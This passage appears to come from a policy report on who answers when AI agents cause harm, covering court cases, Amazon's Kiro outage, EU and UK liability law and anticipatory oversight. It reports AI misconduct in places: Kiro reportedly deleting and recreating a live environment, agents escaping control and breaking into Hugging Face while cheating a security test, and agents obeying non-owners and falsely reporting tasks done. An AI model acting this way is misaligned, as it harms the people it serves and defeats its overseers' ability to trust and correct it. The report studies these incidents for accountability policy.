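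The prosecutor's remark that Vasquez had one job repeats the error of the first headlines about Three Mile Island. It leaves out whether Uber had given her a job that people can do reliably. Uber's changes after the crash suggest that it had not. The company put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds.

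### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether AI was at fault in a 2025 outage, whereas nobody disputed that the automated system in Tempe had failed to recognise a pedestrian. In February 2026, the newspaper reported that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon also offers to customers, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which it was working, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. TechTarget noted that the newspaper also reported at least one other outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

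Amazon replied that the interruption resulted from "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption had affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, that no customers had contacted it about the problem, and that the claim of a second AWS outage was entirely false. It argued that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or a manual change. It had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

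Both accounts of the cause could be true, because an agent deletes something only if its access controls allow it and it decides to. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But its statement doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, and an engineer asked to make the same changes might well have found a less drastic way. If a tool makes choices its user would not have made, "user error" is at best a partial explanation.

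The phrase also doesn't make clear whether the user was the engineer who ran Kiro or somebody else who had set up the permissions. Amazon introduced a review by a second person rather than simply telling engineers to be more careful, which suggests that the problem went beyond either of them.

A further dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon senior vice president Dave Treadwell had written in an email that a weekly meeting would introduce new guardrails, including requiring more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* described this as extra work for a much smaller team, because Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025. According to the Financial Times, which saw two versions of a document for the meeting and was cited by Fortune (2026), the original listed "GenAI-assisted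 changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

Amazon called the reports of new approval requirements false. It said only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI", and said its systems had allowed an engineering team's user error to have a broader impact than it should have. This is an odd description of an incident that began with wrong advice from an AI tool, but Amazon did acknowledge that something other than the engineer needed fixing.

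Amazon's statements fit Elish's point about protecting a technology's reputation, and the company had a commercial reason to protect Kiro's. The statements don't show that a person became a scapegoat, because no engineer has been publicly identified or is known to have been punished. Someone may have deleted the phrase simply to correct a draft that overstated the role of AI, so the deletion doesn't establish intent.

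The reported sign-off rule deserves scrutiny even if Amazon never adopted it, because other companies are likely to consider something similar. Sign-off by a senior engineer is useful when the engineer has time to study each change and the authority to reject it. If the engineer has to approve more changes than anyone could read, the rule mainly gives the company someone to blame.

### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

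Most people who answer for AI at work will never appear in an accident report. The loan workers described earlier come from *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), which compares six workers in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The doctors used AI for suggestions and made the final decisions themselves, whereas the finance workers had to relay an automated system's decisions.

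Lee and colleagues call these finance workers "explainers-of-record" because each had to account for the machine's decision on the bank's behalf. One banker said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer had two customers in very similar situations, one of whom had referred the other. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only tell the refused customer that he didn't know why and was sorry. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical bills or natural disasters. They thought the system had missed this context, but it gave them little opportunity to add it or change the result.

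In this report's terms, these workers had a duty of answerability but lacked the knowledge to fulfil it. They were not necessarily taking the blame, since a customer may be angry with a banker while knowing that the decision came from the computer. The situation still harms both the worker and the customer, who leaves without an explanation.

Staff interviewed in management faced a different pressure. They could depart from the AI's recommendations but had to justify doing so, whereas following them needed little explanation. A recruiting director said that picking another option "feels like the decision that needs defending". An overseer in that position can formally overrule the system but has good reason not to. If the recommendation turns out badly, a manager can point out that the overseer was free to reject it.

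The study interviewed only 16 people, all of whom worked in the United States. Each kind of role came almost entirely from one industry, so the differences between roles might reflect banking or medicine as much as the position of the AI. Lee and colleagues did not interview customers or the executives who bought the systems. The interviews date from 2024 or earlier and concern scheduling, lending and diagnostic software, not agents that run for weeks. They show how a person can end up explaining a machine's decisions, but not how common this is or how often it leads to punishment.

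### Experiments on dividing the blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested whether people favour the machine when they assign blame, in an influential set of experiments published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. The primary driver drove the car, and the secondary driver could override the primary driver. The researchers varied whether each driver was a human or a machine, and which of them made a mistake.

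When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. In one version, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly steered into the pedestrian. But when a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. In these cases, for example, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in.

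The second kind of case resembles Tempe and supports a particular version of Elish's worry. The human's mistake seems to draw attention away from the machine's, so the machine and its maker get too little blame. This is different from blaming the human for something they did not do. The researchers similarly concluded that if juries set the standards for these cars, they might be too lenient on faulty automation.

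Other experiments suggest that people don't always put more blame on the human. Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) gave participants accounts of crashes in which a human and an automated system shared the driving, and varied which of them caused the crash. When the automation had caused it, people judged the crash more harshly, put more blame on the automation and its creators, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) found that people blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree for the same task in bail decisions and expected both to justify their decisions, but assigned humans more of the responsibility for what should happen next. These results don't support a general rule that the human takes the blame. Much depends on whether the human also made a visible mistake.

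A 2025 study in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein and colleagues examined a role closer to an overseer's. About 1,300 US adults acted as mock jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some read that no AI was involved. Others read that an AI system had also missed the problem, or that it had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The jurors then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

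| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist got no significant protection when the AI made the same mistake, and looked considerably worse when the AI got it right. The researchers also told some jurors that half of the AI's alarms were false. This reduced the share who sided with the patient from 73% to 49% in the brain bleed case, but had a much smaller effect in the cancer case.

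These mock jurors read short descriptions and answered alone, without a judge's instructions or any discussion. They also judged only the radiologist, so the study doesn't show how they would have divided the blame with the AI's maker. The results still matter for anyone who oversees an agent that flags its own doubtful actions. Suppose the refund agent had marked all ten wrong refunds in the owner's sample as uncertain. That would look terrible in an inquiry, unless the investigators also learned that the agent marked half of all its refunds as uncertain. An overseer would be wise to make sure the record includes the false alarms.

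### When the charge of scapegoating holds

The loan officer would be a scapegoat if his bank disciplined him for failing to explain the system's refusals, because the system had not given him the reasons. Calling someone a scapegoat is also partly fair when they did fail, but almost anyone in the same post would eventually have failed too and the post's designers had reason to know it. Vasquez's case is partly like this, because it was predictable that her attention would drift, but she could have left the television show off.

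The charge of scapegoating is weaker when an operator neglects a task they could reasonably have done. If more powerful people escape blame, that is a separate wrong and doesn't by itself strengthen the charge. The remedy is to examine their decisions too, without excusing the operator's.

The evidence is also a weaker argument against naming people than critics might suppose. Vasquez and the bank workers were the nearest humans when something went wrong. Uber had not named Vasquez as the person accountable for its test programme, and the bank workers had not agreed to answer for the lending software, so leaving the accountable role empty would not have protected them. Naming an executive who had to explain Uber's move to one operator might have shifted some of the attention from Vasquez to that executive, provided the executive really controlled the decision.

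How much blame the retailer's owner deserves depends on facts that the signatures do not show. If the owner knew the refund policy and had time to read the 20 decisions properly, it is fair to blame them for approving about ten wrong ones. If they could also have paused the agent, they are to blame for many of the later errors too. But if the retailer allowed only 15 minutes a day for the checks, or never explained what a wrong decision looked like, most of the blame belongs to whoever set up the role.

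## The case for making organisations liable instead

Whoever limited the refund agent's owner to 20 checks a day was acting for the retailer, as was whoever signed a contract letting the vendor change the model without notice. Some lawyers and legislators therefore want the deployer and the developer to be liable for an agent's failures.

Supporters of organisational liability argue first that companies control how an AI agent is built and used. The developer designs the model, tests it and decides when to change it. The deployer chooses the agent's task, how many people watch it and how fast it works. An overseer usually decides none of this. The companies also take the profit. A Californian campaign group wrote in support of a liability bill that "those who reap the benefits of AI must also accept the risks", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

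Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Suppose each of the 196 wrong refund decisions costs somebody £50, or £9,800 in all. Testing the new model on 300 past requests might take an engineer a day. A company that expects to pay the £9,800 has good reason to spend that day testing. An individual owner who fears dismissal also has a reason to test, but may have no power to delay the update.

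The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that companies have little reason to limit how much they do if they pay only when they were careless, because any harm that remains after they take reasonable care costs them nothing. Under strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, they pay for that harm as well. The difference matters for agents because a deployer can raise the workload from 400 decisions a day to 4,000 by changing a setting, which means ten times as many mistakes at the same error rate.

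Making organisations liable also helps the people who are harmed. They don't have to work out which of a dozen employees and contractors made the crucial error, and a company is more likely than an employee to have the money or insurance to pay them.

### Vicarious liability without an employee

Vicarious liability already makes employers pay for their workers' wrongs, based on similar reasoning about control, profit and ability to pay. If a shop assistant carelessly emails a customer's home address to a stranger, the shop may have to compensate the customer. It seems natural to apply the same rule when an AI agent sends the email.

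But vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a worker's wrong, and an agent is neither an employee nor a legal person that can commit a wrong. Courts also ask whether the wrong was closely enough connected with the job. That is hard to answer for an agent with a goal as broad as Luna's, since almost anything might help a shop make a profit.

A court that treats an AI agent as a tool will ask whether the company itself was careless. A company that chose and tested its agent sensibly might then owe nothing for a mistake, even if it would have been liable for the same mistake by an employee. Replacing staff with agents could therefore reduce a company's liability without reducing the number of mistakes.

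Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a related difficulty, which is that the user may not have fully chosen the steps that led to the harm and the developer may not have specifically foreseen them. Yao would apply ordinary product law only when the AI is purely a tool, and treats planning between a person and an AI, and an AI drifting on its own, as separate categories. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* doubts that anyone can design a complete scheme in advance, and proposes that courts adapt agency law, the existing rules on acting for someone else, as cases arise. This would avoid guesswork, but people harmed in the early cases would not know what their legal rights were.

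### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its AI avoided these problems by treating the AI as part of a website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

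In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

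Steve Hedley, a private-law scholar, called Moffatt a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially, in an email to other academics headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024). Rivers, who decided the case, found that the airline itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, largely because the chatbot contradicted another page on the same site. He did not apply vicarious or strict liability. Carelessness would be harder to prove against a deployer whose agent passed sensible tests and then went wrong 1% of the time.

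The airline also claimed that its contract terms protected it, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant text. A company that supplied its terms might have done better.

### California's AB 316

California has since ruled out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes this prohibition as narrow.

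Technet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted text lets defendants present evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or companies. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. According to the committee's analysis, no defendant was known to have succeeded with the defence the bill removed.

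AB 316 gives overseers limited protection. It bans a company from blaming the agent, but the company can still argue that a person should have caught the mistake. The ban also covers anyone who "used" the AI, which could include an overseer who is sued personally. That overseer could argue that they could not have prevented the harm, but not simply that the agent acted on its own.

### Strict liability for defective products

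Product liability avoids the question of whether an agent can commit a wrong. A manufacturer, however careful it was, is strictly liable when a defect in its product causes certain kinds of harm. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective, which is different from showing that it once produced a bad result.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, will apply this principle to software, including AI, that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law, and some are late. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) wrote on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

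Several of the directive's rules suit agents that run for months. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't do so if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

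Suppose a defective AI system recommends the wrong dose of a drug, the nurse overseeing it fails to notice, and the patient is injured. Under the directive, the nurse's failure does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, so the manufacturer has less to gain from blaming the nurse in the patient's lawsuit. It may still try to recover some of the money from the hospital later under national law.

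These rules don't cover many of the mistakes that office agents make. The directive gives rights only to individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work, so it doesn't cover someone who has only lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's October warning that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the resulting losses.

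Most deployers also fall outside the directive, because a company that only uses another company's agent is not its manufacturer. The company becomes a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name on the agent, or if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, where everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. However, the Act mainly sets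 duties and penalties and does not give injured people a general right to compensation.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents that go rogue.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Miami jury had to decide how much a manufacturer owes when the person in charge was plainly at fault too. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

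According to the *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla, the claimants said the car should have had three features that it lacked: a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. All three would have made the car less dependent on McGee's attention.

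In August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

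Tesla's appeal is pending before a federal appeals court. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

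The Chamber argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for hazards that aren't there and cause a collision behind it. These are serious arguments about whether the design was defective. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues less convincingly that the punitive award has no basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Punitive damages concern Tesla's own conduct, which could deserve punishment even if McGee was mostly at fault.

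The jury examined both the driver and the company, whereas the prosecution over the Uber crash examined only the driver. But dividing the compensation can leave victims underpaid. McGee's share comes to about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay. Under the EU's new rules, his fault would not have reduced what a manufacturer of a defective car owed to Angulo or to Benavides Leon's family.

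### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK has gone further in protecting the person in the driving seat. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If the company fails in its duties, the regulator can fine it or suspend the authorisation.

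Some of these cars will still need someone who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, this person isn't criminally liable for how it drives, for example if it speeds or drives dangerously. They still have other duties, including having insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

The protection can end after the car issues a transition demand, the Act's term for a signal telling the person to take back control. The car must then keep driving itself safely for a set period, long enough for the person to prepare and take over. Once they take control, or the period runs out, they can be guilty of driving offences again. The car must also be able to deal safely with a person who fails to respond, for example by stopping.

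The certification rules behind the Air France 447 case also depended on how much warning the automation gave the pilot. The UK rule improves on them by requiring the car to handle the situation if the human doesn't. It will still give the human little protection if the period for taking over is too short for someone who hasn't been watching the road, and the Act leaves much of that detail to later rules.

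An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person without waiting for the companies involved to settle who was responsible. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the responsible party, such as the manufacturer.

Neither McGee nor Rafaela Vasquez would have had the new protection, because Autopilot only assists a driver and Uber's car was still being tested. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

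A deployer could adopt a similar rule for its agents. A named person would be accountable for an agent's individual actions only after the agent had asked them for help and given them reasonable time to respond. If nobody responded, the agent would stop, much as IMDA recommends for approvals. But an agent can go wrong without detecting that it needs help; the refund agent, for example, sent no warning in seven weeks.

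### Borrowing from the law on animals

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard propose a model based on the law on dogs, foxes and wolves, animals that can do harm but can't appear in court. They sort AI systems by how dangerous each system is and whether a person or organisation can answer for it (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| Class | Danger | Responsible owner | Example | Who bears the cost |
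|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | A city's business advice chatbot | The organisation that runs it |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | AI that prioritises emergency patients | The hospital or manufacturer |
| Fox | Low | None clear | An open-source model that thousands of developers have modified | Often nobody, unless the creator was malicious or extremely careless |
| Wolf | High | None | A network of agents that earns money and creates more agents | Perhaps nobody, under existing law |

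The proposal is most useful for agents that keep running after everyone has lost interest in them. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock compares an agent that is still running after its task has ended to a stray dog. He suggests that a bank's website could refuse access to any agent without the digital equivalent of a collar identifying its owner. The rule would give deployers a reason to keep an owner on record, and a victim would know whom to sue.

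The analogy works less well when an agent has several possible owners. After a sale, a vendor can change an agent's behaviour overnight, while a breeder doesn't usually change a dog's temperament. Farrar also links the wolf class to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. That example is doubtful because, although the agents escaped their creators' control, everyone knew who the creators were. If losing control of an agent could turn it from a pit bull into a wolf, nobody might be liable for the worst failures of control.

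### Model developers and institutions

The company that sells an agent often builds it on another company's model. Rossini (2026) warns in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in legal liability remain, especially for model developers.

The EU directive closes part of this gap, because a model can count as a component of the agent. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the model's developer is liable alongside the agent's manufacturer. But the developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design or the manufacturer's instructions. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Neither the developer nor the manufacturer is liable under the directive to someone who has only lost money.

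Liability mostly applies after harm has occurred. Ben Green has proposed requiring institutions to justify a system before they adopt it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that they rely on people to do checks that people often can't do well. He also argued that the promise of human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable and shifts responsibility away from the agencies and vendors behind them.

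Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight it proposes. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

A retailer has no comparable public process, but its board could demand the same evidence. Before launch, someone could have hidden ten wrong decisions among the owner's daily samples and counted how many the owner caught. If the owner had missed most of them, the board would have known that the daily check offered little protection. Before anything went wrong, the owner would also have had evidence that the fault lay with the task.

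### How companies can avoid or pass on the cost

Companies may treat damages as a cost of doing business, which is not necessarily a failure of the law. A company that pays for all the harm it causes has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But companies rarely pay for all of it. If an agent wrongly refuses 100 refunds of £50 and only five customers pursue the matter, the company pays £250 for mistakes that cost its customers £5,000. Even small claims can take a long time to pursue, as when Moffatt spent more than a year recovering C$812 from Air Canada.

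Punitive damages can make up some of the difference, but the Chamber argues that large and unpredictable awards discourage companies from developing safety technology. A regulator that could order the company to find and repay all 100 customers would address the problem more directly.

A company that pays compensation may also avoid explaining what went wrong. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before it lost in Miami, according to Electrek's *tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026). In September 2026 it settled a suit over another death, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine, before the case reached a jury. The terms are confidential, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report. The settlement may have been fair to the family, but other drivers learned little from it about the cause of the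 crash.

Organisational liability doesn't stop an employer from punishing the worker closest to the harm, and may even let the employer recover the damages from that worker. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage*, a 1957 British case, a lorry driver injured his father, a fellow employee, while reversing. The company was vicariously liable and its insurers paid the father. The insurers then sued the driver in the company's name, and the House of Lords held that he had to repay the money. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

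Companies can also shift losses to each other by contract. The EU directive stops a manufacturer from limiting by contract what it owes an injured person, but mostly leaves businesses free to decide who ultimately bears the cost. Software vendors commonly cap their liability to business customers, often at the fees paid over the previous year. A deployer with little bargaining power may therefore pay for errors that only the developer could have prevented, which weakens the argument that liability falls on whoever is in control.

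### What is left for a named person

Making an organisation liable settles who pays, but someone still has to find out what happened and explain it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and did not explain why customers should have to check its answers against another page. Moffatt still got the money, but anyone who wanted to prevent another wrong answer needed to know what had happened.

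The Tesla case shows why somebody should also be responsible for the records. Tesla told the claimants that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned the company for what the judge called "willful" and "deliberate" violations. A named person with the duty and authority to preserve an agent's logs would make such a failure less likely. The EU directive gives manufacturers a financial reason to appoint one, since those who fail to disclose evidence risk a presumption that their product was defective.

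An organisation can be liable and still name an accountable person, and its liability can make that person's job fairer. The company covers the loss, while the person keeps the records and explains what happened. They should face discipline only for their own lapses, but the employer has to agree to this because liability rules alone don't require it.

The law would do little in the refund case. If the agent refused a valid request, the customer can still demand the money from the retailer, which owes the refund whether a clerk or an agent made the decision. In California, neither the retailer nor the vendor could defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously. The EU's product rules would not help these customers, because they have lost only money.

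If the agent paid refunds to people who weren't entitled to them, the retailer bears the loss, and its main hope of recovering the money is its contract with the vendor. The contract may not help. If the vendor promised 98% accuracy, for example, a 1% error rate doesn't breach that promise, even though the update made the agent worse.

Either way, the retailer could bear the whole cost and still dismiss the owner. Nobody tested the new model in week 9, perhaps because of how managers negotiated the contract and how much checking they decided to do. Making the retailer liable gives those managers no particular reason to say so if the directors ask.

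## The case for answering for the set-up rather than for each action

The managers who set up the refund agent didn't decide any refunds themselves, but their choices affected every decision it made. A fourth proposal would make people answer for set-up choices, such as what job the agent has, when it must stop and ask, and who looks at the results.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the most developed philosophical account of this proposal in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. In what they call anticipatory oversight, before an agent starts work, a person they call the principal sets the conditions it will work under. The principal later inspects what the agent did and revises the conditions for the next round.

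### Why checking actions and checking totals both fall short

Their main example is a secretary agent. A research group leader hands it her work correspondence, and it sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on anything that needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour.

She could approve every item, but at 40 items an hour and a minute each, that would take 40 minutes of every hour, and she might as well answer the email herself. If she looked only at totals, she would see that the agent declined 30 meetings last week, which would look normal for a busy person, but she would not see that most of the requests came from her students.

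That pattern can arise without a single bad decision. Students tend to ask at short notice, when a journalist or collaborator has already taken the slot, so the agent has a good reason for each refusal. After a week of such refusals, she has almost stopped supervising her students. The agent might also forward an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who asks for it. Forwarding it once is defensible, but after half a dozen times a confidential draft is in circulation.

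The refund fault was easier to catch because each of the 196 decisions was wrong by itself, and a careful reader who had the policy could have seen that. But a reader who checked every one of the secretary agent's refusals might have approved them all, so more checking would not solve the problem.

A breakdown of refusals by type of sender would help, because she would see the pattern at once. But she would ask for it only if she had already thought about what she owed her students. Baum and colleagues conclude that the principal has to set out the standard for judging the whole pattern before the agent starts.

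### What the principal writes down, and how she revises it

They call the written standard a normative agenda, and it has four kinds of content. Here is how it might look for the secretary agent and the retailer's refund agent.

| Part of the agenda | Secretary agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep correspondence moving and protect research time | Pay valid claims quickly and refuse invalid ones |
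| Limits on authority | May decline meetings, but may not send unpublished work outside the group | May pay up to £200 without asking |
| Considerations | Supervising students is part of the job, even when they ask late | A customer with a faulty product should not lose out over a missing receipt |
| Escalation triggers | Ask when the same student has been refused twice | Stop and ask when the model changes |

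The considerations are there because rules can't cover every case. Suppose the agent may decline unsolicited requests from the media, and a long-standing collaborator who also writes for a newspaper asks for an interview. The permission plainly shouldn't apply, though nobody wrote an exception, and a longer rule would still miss other cases. A human secretary would learn this from working in the office, and a manager could ask whether they understood why it mattered. An agent lacks that background, so the principal has to write down her reasons as well as her rules.

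She won't manage to write them all down. In the example, she never mentioned that students matter, because supervising them had always been part of her job. At the end of the first week she reads through the refusals, notices how many went to students, realises what she left out, and adds the consideration and the trigger. A week later she checks whether the refusals have changed. If they haven't, she wrote the right thing and the system failed to act on it, which is a separate fault that someone else must answer for.

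She also periodically reviews longer stretches of work, with input from the people the agent affects, and rethinks the whole agenda when her own job changes. Baum and colleagues reserve live intervention, which people do badly over long periods, for when an escalation trigger fires.

All this requires software that can work with reasons and exceptions, not just a flat list of rules. It has to keep enough material for the principal to see patterns, but no more than one person can read, so a million automatic justifications would be too many. It also has to apply her revisions before the next inspection.

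Baum and colleagues think current agents probably don't meet these demands in any serious sense. They conclude that if a high-risk deployment can't be overseen effectively unless agents meet them, organisations should postpone it. Their main evidence is *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers attacked live agents to find weaknesses. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. A study designed to provoke failures can't show how common they are in ordinary use. It is stronger evidence for caution about high-risk uses than for the view that nobody can oversee today's agents.

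### Meaningful human control

The proposal builds on the idea of meaningful human control, which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. They gave it two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that if those reasons were different, its behaviour would be different too.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

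The retailer could test for tracking by changing the returns period from 30 days to 60 in a test copy of the policy and checking whether the agent's decisions changed as they should. Tracing is more of a problem, because perhaps nobody understood both the model and the refund policy after the update in week 9. If so, the agent was not under meaningful human control, even though an owner signed a record every day.

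A system can track some reasons and miss others. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a self-driving car that slows, merges and gives way perfectly but doesn't account for the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The secretary agent fails in the same way, because it responds to the reasons in each message but misses her commitment to her students, which isn't stated in any single message.

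Another philosopher, Herman Veluwenkamp, raised a worry about whose reasons a system tracks. Everyone has some reason to respect confidences, so an agent's protecting confidential drafts does not by itself show that this particular woman controls it or should answer for it. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons reach the agenda through her roles. She has to protect these drafts as a member of this institution, and make time for these students as their supervisor. This reply is useful for long deployments because, if responsibility comes with a role, one person can hand it to another.

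### Answering without being at fault

Suppose the principal writes a sensible agenda and inspects the results conscientiously, but the agent leaks a confidential draft without any earlier warning sign. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for the leak. They call this strict moral answerability, an idea that Maximilian Kiener, one of the four, developed in earlier work.

Being answerable in this sense means owing someone reasons. If asked about the refused students, she might justify what happened by showing that the other commitments were more urgent. Or she might excuse it by admitting that the agenda should have protected students but showing that she could not reasonably have known. She could also reply that the harm fell outside her role, or that the agent did not cause it. If none of this is true, she can acknowledge the failure and apologise. She is open to blame only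 if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

Her duty to answer is "strict" in the sense of strict liability, meaning that it does not depend on fault. She owes an answer to particular people, such as the student who lost supervision or the collaborator whose draft leaked, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

One objection draws on the philosopher David Shoemaker's view that people are answerable only if they had the opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they did. People lack that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that the person who set up the agent had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against that type of harm. She did not foresee this leak, but she knew that an agent with access to drafts might leak one.

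The reply is persuasive as long as the type of harm is reasonably narrow. A research leader can take precautions against leaks of confidential drafts, but making her answerable for "anything that goes wrong with email" would include events that no sensible precaution could have covered. The organisation therefore has to agree the scope of the role in advance, or an inquiry may define it too broadly afterwards.

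The proposal appeals to people worried about scapegoats mainly because it separates giving answers from taking blame, but people may not respect that distinction. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments on how people judge harm involving a human and an AI. Participants assigned more causal responsibility to the AI when the human set the goal and the AI chose the means, but more to the human when the human set both, even though the human was further from the outcome.

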